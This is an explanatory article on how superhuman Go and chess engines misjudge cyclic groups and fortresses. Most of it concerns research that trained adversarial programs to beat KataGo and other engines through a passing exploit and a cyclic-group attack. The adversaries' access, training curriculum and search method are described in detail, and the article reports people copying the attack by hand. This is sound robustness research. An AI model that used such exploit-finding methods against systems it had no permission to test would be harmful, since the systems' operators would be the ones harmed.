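# Human concepts that superhuman game engines misjudge: cyclic groups in Go and fortresses in chess

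## The two games, the engines and what it means to grasp a concept

Go and chess engines are computer programs that choose moves and estimate which side is winning. The best of them beat every human player in ordinary games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top Go professional Lee Sedol in a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that Go players now take inspiration from AlphaGo's games.

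Yet engines of this strength misjudge some positions that amateurs read correctly. The two cases researchers have studied most closely are cyclic groups in Go, which are chains of stones that form a ring around other stones, and fortresses in chess, which are positions where the side with less material can hold out indefinitely.

### Go: groups, eyes and rings

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with only one liberty is in atari. When the opponent fills that last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, however large it is, so one misjudged group can reverse a game that looked decided.

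A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then counts the points it occupies plus the empty points that it alone surrounds. White, who moves second, gets a few points in compensation. Players may not recreate an earlier board position, which prevents endless back-and-forth captures. Before counting, people usually agree which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them. Programs mostly skip this step. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, ran their experiments on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, under rules that score the final board automatically. Those rules remove an enemy stone only if it lies inside a group that no sequence of moves could capture.

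A group becomes permanently safe by enclosing two separate empty spaces, or eyes. KGS's *Living Groups*, a beginner's tutorial from an online Go server, gives the standard argument. Suppose White has completely surrounded a black group that has two one-point eyes. White must fill both eyes to capture the group, but a white stone played in one eye has no liberties while the other is open, so the move is suicide. A group with only one eye dies, because White can fill the outside first and play into the eye last. Some eyes are false, meaning that the opponent can threaten part of the surrounding group and force its owner to fill the space.

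Often two enemy groups hem each other in and neither has two eyes. Then the players count liberties to find out which group will die first. Here is such a race with a ring in it, where B is a black stone, W a white stone and a dot an empty point:

```
.  W  W  W  W  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  .  B  W
W  B  W  .  W  .  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  .  B  W
W  B  B  B  B  B  B  W
.  W  W  W  W  W  W  .
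```

Black's 18 stones form a closed ring around eight white stones, and a white wall, assumed safe, encloses the ring. The ring has no eye and exactly three liberties, in the short empty column on its inner right side. The white stones inside share those three liberties and have a fourth, their own eye. If Black moves first and fills one of the shared points, White fills another. Black cannot fill the last one, because that would remove the ring's final liberty while White still had the eye. White fills it and captures 19 black stones, the original 18 and the one Black added to the ring. Black was lost from the start, which anyone can find by tracing the ring once and counting each liberty once.

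*Adversarial policies in Go*, a website of sample games, describes the pattern that defeats engines as three layers: a group inside, a ring around it, and an outer encirclement. Wang and colleagues define the ring, or cyclic group, by its connections. It loops around and joins itself, whereas an ordinary group branches like a tree, so that a walk along any branch reaches an end.

Some rings are safe, so the concept is harder to grasp than a rule that every ring is in danger. A false eye is normally worthless because enemy stones split the stones around it into separate chains, each of which needs another eye. In a ring, those chains may connect around the other side, which makes the eye real. *False eyes and snakes* collects five professional games, played between 1967 and 2019, in which circular groups live with the help of such eyes. In the oldest, the final of a 1967 Korean cup between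 Kang Cheolmin and Yoon Kihyun, a white group survived on one ordinary eye and three of these. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, posting as lightvector, attributes the engines' trouble specifically to groups that wrap back on themselves, which he says are rare in natural games.

### Chess: material, draws and fortresses

Chess players measure material, the pieces still on the board, in pawns. They usually count a knight or a bishop as about three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. A large lead in material normally wins, because the stronger side can trade off the remaining pieces and turn a pawn into a new queen. But the goal is checkmate, so extra material doesn't help if it can't lead to one.

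A chess game is drawn by stalemate when the player to move is not in check and has no legal move. A player may also claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Under these rules, a defender who can keep making safe moves while the attacker makes no progress will get a draw.

In one simple fortress, White is ahead by the equivalent of four pawns but cannot win. White has a king, a bishop that moves on dark squares, and a pawn on the a-file, at the left edge of the board. Black has only a king, in the corner where the pawn would have to become a queen. That corner is a light square, so the bishop can never attack it, and Black can keep stepping out of the corner and back. If White takes away the neighbouring squares, Black has no legal move and the game is drawn by stalemate.

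Larger fortresses use a wall of pawns. In a problem that W. E. Rudolph composed in 1912, White gives up its last pieces to lock the pawns together across the board. Black ends up ahead by two rooks and a bishop, worth about thirteen pawns, but can't get through, so White draws by moving the king back and forth.

Whether a position is a fortress depends on best play, and people can misjudge this too, even when they are confident. In a 1959 game against Ferriz, Norman Whitaker aimed for a position with a rook against a queen and declared it a draw, arguing that the queen could not mate alone and the black king could not come to help. Endgame tablebases, which list the result of best play for every position with few pieces, later showed that Black had a forced win in 19 moves.

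### How AlphaZero-style programs choose a move

Every engine combines search, which is looking ahead through possible moves, with evaluation, which is scoring the positions where the search stops. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, explains that engines need both because no program can search to the end of most games, so it has to stop and score an unfinished position. Engines differ in how much they rely on each.

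One family of engines is modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. It includes KataGo and Leela Zero, which play Go, and Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess. Each uses a neural network with two outputs. The policy output, also called the policy network, assigns every legal move a probability of being the right choice. The value output, or value network, estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of positions one at a time, and the number of positions it examines for a move is called the number of visits.

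On each visit the program starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree. At a position $x$ where its own side is to move, it follows the move $c$ that maximises

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \, P(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Wang and colleagues give this formula for KataGo, where $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over everything examined so far after $c$, $P(c)$ is the policy network's probability for $c$, $S$ is the number of positions in the tree at and below a given point, and $\alpha$ is a constant. At the opponent's turns, the program reverses the signs and follows the move that looks worst for its own side. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it, runs the network on it once and updates the averages above it. After the last visit, the program chooses a move, strongly favoring those it visited most.

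An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Let $\alpha$ be 1, and let the tree hold 101 positions, so that the square root is 10. Move A has 98 visits, an average value of 0.60 and a policy probability of 0.50, which gives 0.65. Move B has one visit, a value of 0.50 and a probability of 0.10, which gives 1.00. Move C also has one visit and a value of 0.50, but its probability is only 0.005, which gives about 0.53. The program therefore looks at B next. If A's average holds steady, the program won't visit C again until the tree contains roughly 2,000 positions. Search can therefore correct a policy network that underrates a good move, but the correction may be slow. It can correct the value network only if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network scores properly.

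The network learns both outputs through self-play, in which the program plays against itself. Training reduces the squared gap between the value estimate and the actual result of the game, and brings the move probabilities closer to the share of visits that search gave each move. The improved network guides better search, which supplies better targets for the next round. Wang and colleagues report that the KataGo network they studied had learned from about 57 million games. Those games contain only positions that arose in self-play.

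### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish, the leading chess engine, searches far more positions and does much less computation on each. It uses alpha-beta search. Suppose the engine has found a move that guarantees a score of at least +0.5, and then finds that the opponent's first reply to a second move leads to −3. The second move can be worth no more than −3, because the opponent can choose that reply, so the engine skips all the other replies. It does this at every level of the tree, and the reductions multiply. The engine searches to a small depth first and then to progressively greater depths, measured in plies (one ply is one turn by one player).

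Skipping refuted moves in this way does not change the result of the search. Stockfish also takes shortcuts that can go wrong, which *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) describes in detail. It drops lines that look hopeless by a wide margin. It also sorts the moves in each position by how promising they look and searches the later ones less deeply. A reported depth of 30 therefore does not mean the engine has checked every line of 30 plies.

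Stockfish scores the position at the end of a line with a small neural network, shallow enough to run very quickly on an ordinary processor. It formerly relied on handwritten rules about material, king safety and other features, and Stockfish 16.1 removed the last of them in 2024. The score is in pawn units, so +1.00 means White has an advantage of about one pawn, and 0.00 means an even game or a draw. Maharaj and colleagues converted such scores into approximate winning chances for White, where −2.84 corresponds to 16% and +3.99 to 91%. Leela Chess Zero uses winning chances internally but commonly displays pawn units as well, so the two engines' outputs look alike.

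Maharaj and colleagues compared the two methods on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed endgame that stumped several grandmasters in 1987. White wins by a long line that includes a knight sacrifice. At depth 30, Stockfish 14 scored the position −2.84, and its top five moves did not include the winning first move. By depth 39, after 18 minutes on a laptop-class processor, it had found the move and raised the score to +3.99. Leela Chess Zero examined 60 million positions in a corrected version of the puzzle and never found the win. It spent 92.5% of them on a different first move, to which its policy network gave twice the probability of the winning one. Once the researchers played the right first move for it, Leela found the forced mate after 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million. One puzzle and two 2021 programs are too little evidence to rank the methods, but the results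 do show that Stockfish's sorting of moves delayed its discovery of the win and that Leela's policy network misdirected its search.

The example also shows that an engine's score for a position depends on how much it searches. More search usually makes the score more accurate, but in a fortress it may not, because the material lead remains at the end of almost every line, however long.

### Strength in ordinary play

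Both games use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18 (2026), the engine is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and it searches more than 500 million positions a second on the best machines. Stockfish 19, also from 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 in tests and consistently finishes first in engine championships. Leela Chess Zero is almost as strong. According to the Stockfish 17 release notes, it is generally considered the strongest engine that runs on graphics processors, and Stockfish's own network trains on positions scored by a Leela network.

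For KataGo, Wang and colleagues estimated ratings from a chain of matches between programs. The 2022 network they tested rated about 2,740, the level of a weak professional, when it played the policy network's choice without search. With 512 visits it reached about 4,500, when the best human was rated 3,845. They put the superhuman threshold at about 128 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put it at 64 in their tests of a later KataGo network. These figures are extrapolations, and they assume that strength is transitive, so that a program that beats a second program, which beats a human, should also beat the human. This assumption is sound for ordinary opponents but fails for programs trained solely to beat KataGo.

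### Three tests of grasping a concept

Most of the evidence about whether an engine grasps what a ring or a fortress is comes from its behaviour, because its inner workings are hard to read. That behaviour can be tested in three separate ways.

The judgement test compares the engine's estimate with the true result of the position, and a wrong estimate is an evaluation error. In Go, the estimate should reflect whether the ring will live, and in a chess fortress it should be close to 0.00.

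The playing test checks whether the engine's move keeps the best result the position allows. A move that gives up a win or a draw is a playing error.

The transfer test repeats the judgement and playing tests after changing details that do not affect the true result, such as the size of the ring or the square an idle piece stands on. An engine that has the concept should still pass both tests.

All three need a correct answer to compare with. Tablebases provide it for small chess endings, and elsewhere researchers rely on expert analysis or play the position out. All three also need a stated search budget, since the same engine may fail with 1,000 visits and pass with a million.

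An engine can misjudge a position and still play it correctly. For example, an engine that is a bishop and a pawn ahead in the corner fortress described above might score the position +4. That score is badly wrong, but there is no win to miss, so the engine shuffles its pieces and draws, as a perfect player would. The error starts to matter when the engine has a choice. Klein gives the example of a 2008 internet game between the program Rybka and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The position was completely blocked and Rybka had more material. Rybka rated its position above a draw by repetition, so it avoided repeating, eventually made a bad move to do so, and lost.

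In Go, a weak network can play well for the wrong reasons. At one stage of its training, Wang and colleagues' attacker reliably beat later, stronger KataGo networks that were playing without search. It lured them into building a large group with few liberties, though most of these groups were not yet rings. An early, much weaker KataGo network made this mistake less often. The team's Go expert reviewed a small sample of games and doubted that this network judged the positions any better. In the expert's reading, it made many safe, defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. Although the sample was small, the case shows why a good move is poor evidence of good judgement.

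Because policy and value are separate outputs, a network without search may correctly rate a group as savable and still give the saving move almost no probability.

The transfer test has produced the most striking failures. Wang and colleagues built pairs of Go positions that differ by the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, so that the ring is closed in one position and broken in the other. The change doesn't affect any group's liberties, whether any group lives or dies, or the best moves, and it shifts the score by at most a point. Many KataGo networks, evaluating without search, still gave very different estimates for the two positions. The team used only a few pairs, but both positions in each pair have the same true result, so if the estimates differ widely, at least one must be wrong.

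Tseng and colleagues found the same problem when they trained KataGo against a series of attackers whose rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. To people, the differences were subtle and each version was about as easy to defend against as the last. The networks' defence did not carry over smoothly from one version to the next, although the researchers describe cyclic shapes as something "amateur humans easily learn".

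## Programs trained to beat KataGo

Michael Dennis, a member of Wang's team, composed a position that KataGo handled badly, and this prompted the first large experiment on cyclic groups. The team's paper shows a similar position, in which Black has several columns of stones with gaps between them. Black can always win by following a simple rule: if White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any two. The connected columns surround a large white group, which Black then captures. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games.

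That board would not come up in a real game, because KataGo would have to play moves that help create it. The team therefore tested whether an opponent that starts from an empty board and plays only legal moves can steer KataGo into a position it misjudges. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the victim. Adam Gleave and others had tried this kind of attack in 2020, but on simulated robots that performed below human level.

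### The adversary's access and the measure of success

The adversary places stones or passes, like any other player. The only difference is that it can run the victim's neural network on any position and read the output, though it has no access to the network's weights. Anyone with a copy of a Go program has this level of access, and KataGo is free to download. The victim does not change during the attack, so it cannot learn from its losses.

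Game theorists use the term exploitability for the most that any opponent could gain against a fixed player:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma, \pi) - v^{*}$$

Here $\pi$ is the fixed player, $\sigma$ ranges over all possible opponents, and $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the opponent's average result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The last term, $v^{*}$, is the result under perfect play by both sides, which is 0 if the players take each colour equally often. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, but any trained opponent gives a lower bound on it. For example, an adversary that wins 97.3% of its games has an average result of 0.973 − 0.027, or 0.946.

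A high win rate against KataGo does not by itself reveal a blind spot, because a perfect Go player would presumably win every game too. Wang and colleagues therefore also tracked how much computation the adversary needed, since anyone could produce a stronger program by training KataGo for longer. They also checked whether the adversary played well against other opponents.

### Learning from games against a frozen victim

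The program trains much as KataGo did, except that it plays against the victim instead of itself. It learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to beat the victim rather than imitate it.

The team also had to change the tree search. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search assumes that the opponent will look for the reply that the searching program's own network judges best, so it undervalues traps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a move leaves the adversary a 5% chance of winning if the victim replies correctly and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Ordinary search explores the correct reply more and more often, so its estimate for the move falls towards 5%. But if the victim's policy network gives the correct reply a probability of only 2%, the adversary's chance of winning against this victim is about 93%.

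The modified search draws the victim's moves at random from the victim's own policy network. The adversary still chooses its own moves with the usual formula, but the formula's averages and counts leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there.

This is a perfect model of a victim that plays without search, but a poor model of one that searches, since search often changes the policy network's choice of move. A more exact version runs the victim's whole search every time the victim is to move in the adversary's tree, but the added computation grows in proportion to the victim's visits. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, this version takes thousands of times more computation. The team used the simpler version for training and for most matches.

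The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and needed about 1/48 as much computation per position. It began with random weights and at first lost nearly every game. It could still learn from those losses because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict more than who wins, such as who will own each point at the end.

The team trained the adversary with a curriculum so that it would face opponents it could sometimes beat. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early one and move to a later one each time its win rate passed a threshold. For the main attack, it played a sequence of eleven networks without search, ending with the strongest network that had a reliable rating at the time. The team then raised that network's search in steps, from 2 visits to 131,072, and required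 a 75% win rate before each increase.

### The passing exploit

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary learned to take one corner of the board and leave the rest to KataGo, scatter a few hopeless stones through KataGo's area, and then pass. KataGo passes too, which ends the game.

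Human players would remove the opponent's scattered stones as dead and award KataGo an easy win. Under the automatic scoring, the stones stay on the board, so the empty space around them touches both colours and counts for neither player. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move from losing by 86.

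Some Go players objected that this attack exploited a technicality. The team replied that KataGo had trained on these rules more than on any other set, received them as an input, and had its optional features for human-style scoring switched off. KataGo therefore did fail under the rules of the match, but the failure has little to do with concepts that people use in Go. The adversary won only 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits, and the attack stopped working at 32 or more.

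The team blocked the passing adversary by adding a rule to KataGo's code that stops the program from passing while it has a legal move outside territory that is permanently its own. The adversary then lost all 1,600 games in one test. The patched program was only slightly weaker in ordinary play, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each.

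The patch created a new weakness, however. Sometimes two enemy groups are locked in a standoff, called seki, where whoever plays first loses stones. Both players should leave a seki alone, but the patched program may have no other move outside its safe territory. The team trained another adversary, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, and it learned to set up such standoffs. It beat the patched program but lost to the unpatched one, so any result against the patched program also needs checking against the original.

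### The cyclic attack in one game

With passing blocked, the team trained a new adversary from scratch. For a long time it beat only networks that played without search. The team's Go expert found no consistent plan in its early wins, but later it won by capturing large groups that were short of liberties. At around 270 million training steps, it settled on capturing cyclic groups. At around 500 million steps, it began to win consistently against victims that used search. The final version was trained for 545 million steps.

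The expert, Kellin Pelrine, is ranked 6 dan, a high amateur grade. Pelrine describes a typical win in *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, and at greater length in the paper. The adversary played White, and the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

White's opening moves were poor. Before move 10, Black's estimate of its own winning chances was above 90%, and a strong human would also have been well ahead in Black's place. At move 20 White began to build the bait, a compact square of four stones in one quarter of the board. The square was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helped White later, because Black was already so strong in the centre that it could leave White's moves there unanswered.

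At move 74 White began to use the dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves it built a loose wall around the black stones in the upper left, and Black's stones connected to form a ring around the dead stones. Black could have broken out for much of this time. At move 189 it still had a straightforward move that would have saved the ring and won the game by a huge margin. Pelrine judged that a person who had played for only a few months might have found it. Black played elsewhere, and after that nothing could save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black never came close to making up the loss.

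KataGo badly misjudges these games. Its value network typically puts its winning chances above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, though in some games it swings back and forth first. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident. KataGo's high estimate also helps explain its bad moves. If the ring looks safe and the game looks won, a defensive move appears to gain nothing, so the program has no reason to prefer it.

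The adversary gives away most of the board to try to capture one ring of stones, so the margins are large whether it wins or loses. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the site, lists ten sample games against the patched victim with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two, by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

### Win rates and the effect of search

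The final adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

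The matches against the unpatched program show that the cyclic attack does not depend on the patch. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human. Ten million visits is about 76 times the highest number the adversary faced in training, and takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The two figures for very deep search are less precise than the others because 50 games leave a wide margin of error. The 95% interval around 72% runs from about 58% to 84%. To finish those games in a reasonable time, the team ran many search threads in parallel, which makes KataGo slightly weaker for a given number of visits.

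Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it attacked, but less than 2% as many games. The victim's deep searches late in the curriculum accounted for most of the adversary's training computation. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits.

The falling win rates suggest that search protects KataGo to some extent, but they don't measure how well it judges rings. The adversary's model of the victim becomes less accurate as the victim searches more. A victim that searches deeply might also build fewer rings, and so lose less often without judging them any better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is unlikely to eat a poisonous one, but may be no good at recognising it.

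To separate these effects, Pelrine took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more search in those positions. It chose a winning move in five of the ten with 50,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000. More search therefore finds the defence in many cases, and an ordinary user could easily run that much. The sample is small, and Pelrine had picked positions with a clear right and wrong move.

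The adversary beat deeper search with traps that took more moves to close. In 25 wins against a victim with ten million visits, the ring was captured an average of 8.4 moves after the victim's last chance, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the earlier adversary against the weaker search. One would expect this if the value network keeps misjudging the ring until its capture is close, since search has to reach that point to correct the error. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. Those positions came from games in which deep search had already failed, so they are better evidence of how far the error can persist as search deepens than of how often it does.

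Some of KataGo's wins with deep search were due to the adversary's mistakes. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits, and in five of those it had trapped a ring and had a certain win before it blundered. The team replayed the five positions with the more exact search, which also simulates the victim's search. The adversary found the right move in each case, though the simulated search needed from 10 to 100,000 visits. If it had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. The published rates are therefore lower bounds on how vulnerable KataGo was.

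### Untuned matches against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

An adversary trained against one network might exploit a quirk found only in that network. To test this, the team played the same adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move and Facebook's ELF OpenGo with 80,000. At these settings, both programs usually beat KataGo with 128 visits, roughly the point at which KataGo becomes superhuman. A weaker ELF network had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

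The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, and its actual opponents kept playing different ones. According to the team, it won these games with the cyclic attack.

The results show that programs other than KataGo have the weakness too, but not how severe it is in them. A low win rate against Leela Zero might mean that it judges cyclic groups better, that it forms them less readily, or only that the adversary predicted its moves badly. People who have learned the attack can adapt to a new opponent during a game, and have beaten several of these programs by hand.

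### An adversary that loses to beginners

The adversary that beats KataGo is a weak Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, won both his games against it, by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black, according to *Human games* on the project's site. The team also ran it for a month on the KGS server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

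The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the adversary, so the results are non-transitive. Elo ratings can't represent such a cycle. A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so the matches at 4,096 visits, taken alone, would rank the adversary as the best Go player in the world by a wide margin.

The main reason for attributing the wins to a specific blind spot is that the adversary beats KataGo but loses to novices. If it had won by playing better Go, it would have beaten novices easily. KataGo isn't generally weak either, since professionals lose to it. The remaining explanation is that the adversary's style of play leads KataGo into an error that ordinary opponents, including very strong ones, seldom provoke.

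Two smaller results support this interpretation. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits did not raise its win rate, and may have lowered it, so its success does not seem to depend on searching further ahead. When the team tried smaller boards, the adversary built rings only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, and it won only on those boards.

One flaw in the human tests is that the adversary's search modeled its human opponents as KataGo. With a better model of people, it might have lost less heavily. The team doubts it would have won, because the attack carried over poorly even to some other KataGo networks.

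KataGo was part of this circle even though it was among the strongest players in existence. Earlier theory had given some reason to expect otherwise. Under idealised conditions, certain forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as the players get stronger, so circles of this kind should occur mainly among weak players.

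### A similar attack on AlphaZero

At about the same time, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a replica of AlphaZero. Their aim in *Approximate Exploitability* was to find a general way to estimate how badly a program can lose. Fixing one player's strategy turns a two-player game into a one-player problem, so they could train the attackers with ordinary reinforcement learning. Like Wang's team, they ran a tree search that predicted the victim's moves with the victim's own policy network, while the victim itself searched with 800 simulations per move, a measure comparable to visits.

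The first comparison was between two versions of AlphaZero. One had learned its value estimates from final results, as in the original program, and the other from its own estimates 25 steps later. The second version was stronger, winning about 77% of the games between them, but it was also easier to exploit. The attacker won roughly 40% of its games against the second version and only 20% against the first version.

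The attack improved greatly when the group used a curriculum that gradually raised the victim's simulations per move from one to 800. Timbers and colleagues put the resulting win rate at around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same chart as showing a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations.

The AlphaZero replica was not publicly available, so Wang's team could only estimate its strength through chains of comparisons with other programs. The estimates ranged from about the level of the 300th-best human to slightly superhuman. The KataGo experiment is stronger evidence that a superhuman program can make a gross error, because KataGo is undoubtedly superhuman at 4,096 visits and above.

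The AlphaZero study makes it less likely that the weakness comes from a quirk in KataGo's code, since a different group successfully attacked another program of the same general design. But it does not show that AlphaZero misjudged cyclic groups, because its brief discussion of Go gives win rates without describing the winning moves.

### Rings in ordinary games

The adversary sets out to create rings, so its 97% win rate against KataGo does not show how often KataGo misplays them in ordinary games. Even in the ten of its losses that Pelrine examined, the adversary had built a ring or come within one stone of doing so. Ordinary opponents do not try to build rings, and rings seldom arise by accident. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players, including professionals, used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang's team knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

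That history explains how the error could go unnoticed, but the error may still have misled players. When a ring occurred in a game someone was analysing, KataGo could have given a badly wrong estimate even though no one was trying to attack it, and a player who trusted the engine might never have questioned it.

The method also cannot produce a full list of a program's weaknesses. Training rewards any win, so an adversary tends to settle on the first weakness it can use reliably. The cyclic attack appeared only after the team had blocked the passing exploit, and other errors may remain undiscovered. The matches don't show what goes wrong inside the network, which the team investigated separately. The victim also stayed frozen, whereas KataGo's developer could retrain it and began doing so in December 2022, though Tseng and colleagues later beat retrained networks with new cyclic attacks.

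Wang and colleagues did not try to measure how often the error matters in normal play. That would require collecting rings from ordinary games and comparing KataGo's estimates with the correct results.

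## People who beat Go engines by hand

Go players had seen engines misjudge rings before anyone trained a program to exploit the error. They call a large ring that lives on otherwise false eyes a two-headed dragon. After the cyclic attack became public, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, wrote that AlphaZero-style programs were already known to misjudge these shapes often. The developer had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on them a couple of years earlier, and both had a lot of trouble.

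A player who knows that an engine misjudges cyclic groups still has to bring one about against an opponent that plays almost everything else better. According to lightvector, the trained adversary was the first program built to play for such positions. Its games gave people a working method to copy.

### Kellin Pelrine's games

Pelrine, the 6-dan amateur who analysed the adversary's games for Wang's team, studied its game records and then used the method without any help from a computer. *Human games* lists these results:

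| Opponent | Setting | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS | Standard KGS play | Won 14 of 15 games |
| JBXKata005 | Nine extra stones for the bot | Won one game |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | Won one game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | Won 6 of 9 games |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | Won one game |

JBXKata005, a 9 dan bot, ran a customised version of KataGo and was the strongest bot available on the server at the time. Its operator had no connection with the team. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it (93%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to almost 100%). In the game he lost, the attack still captured a ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

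In the most lopsided of these results, Pelrine gave the bot a nine-stone handicap and won. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and has extra stones on the board before White's first move, usually nine at most. Wang and colleagues write that a professional with a nine-stone handicap would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

However, the handicap may have hindered the attack less than it would hinder ordinary play. KataGo tends to neglect a ring when it rates the game as won, and with nine extra stones it should rate the game as won from the first move.

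At 100,000 visits, KataGo searched about 24 times as much as in the adversary's main matches. It also used a newer network that its developer had trained for a tournament, which should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary learned to beat. One win against each engine at this setting shows that the attack can succeed, but one win is too few to estimate a success rate.

Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, while the trained adversary won only 6.1% of its games against that engine. Some of the difference may be because Leela Zero searched less against Pelrine (4,096 visits, compared with up to 40,000 against the adversary). But Pelrine could also adjust to Leela Zero's moves, whereas the adversary's search still predicted the moves KataGo would play.

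Other people have since repeated the attack by hand. Wang and colleagues list successes against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent. The list has no win rates, so it shows how widespread the weakness is among engines but not how severe it is in each. FineArt is the most informative example because Tencent has not released the program, so an outsider can't run its network on chosen positions, as the adversary did with KataGo's, and has to learn the attack on another engine.

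### An idea instead of a sequence of moves

The human player builds a small group that looks dead inside the opponent's area and lets the opponent's stones form a ring around it. The player then surrounds the ring loosely and from a distance, so that no single move looks urgent, and fills its liberties once it can no longer escape.

The attack worked in games that started with nine handicap stones on the board, and against Leela Zero, whose network learned from different games than KataGo's did. Someone who had only memorised a winning game would not know how to continue after the first unfamiliar reply. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the attack as "a strategy that a human can learn and act on" and contrast it with a special sequence of moves.

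To carry out the attack, Pelrine also had to judge correctly in each game whether the ring could still connect to safety or make two eyes, and which side would run out of liberties first. Those judgements held up as the opponent and the surrounding position changed, while engines searching 100,000 positions per move got the same rings wrong. This is close to the transfer test described earlier, applied to a person and an engine in the same game. Pelrine is a strong player who had studied the attack closely, so the games don't show how weak a player could be and still make it work.

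Tony Wang, the novice who beat the cyclic adversary, also beat the passing adversary twice, by 314.5 and 253.5 points. A beginner could beat the cyclic adversary without understanding rings, for instance by never surrounding the bait or by defending every group that looks weak. Pelrine's games are better evidence than the novices' wins that people grasp the concept, since Pelrine had to set up the ring and judge it.

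### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo in July 2026

Pelrine's wins are weak evidence of how KataGo does against a person who plays normal Go. The best recent evidence is a three-game match in Seoul, which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won 2–1 against KataGo with a large head start.

Shin took Black with a two-stone handicap. As the American Go teacher Nate Morse explained to Lantz in *go lives*, Black places two stones before White moves, as if White had passed once, and White receives only half a point of compensation instead of the usual seven or so. Morse puts the total advantage at 18 or 18.5 points.

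The time limits also favoured Shin. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. In a 290-move game, that gave KataGo about 48 minutes in total.

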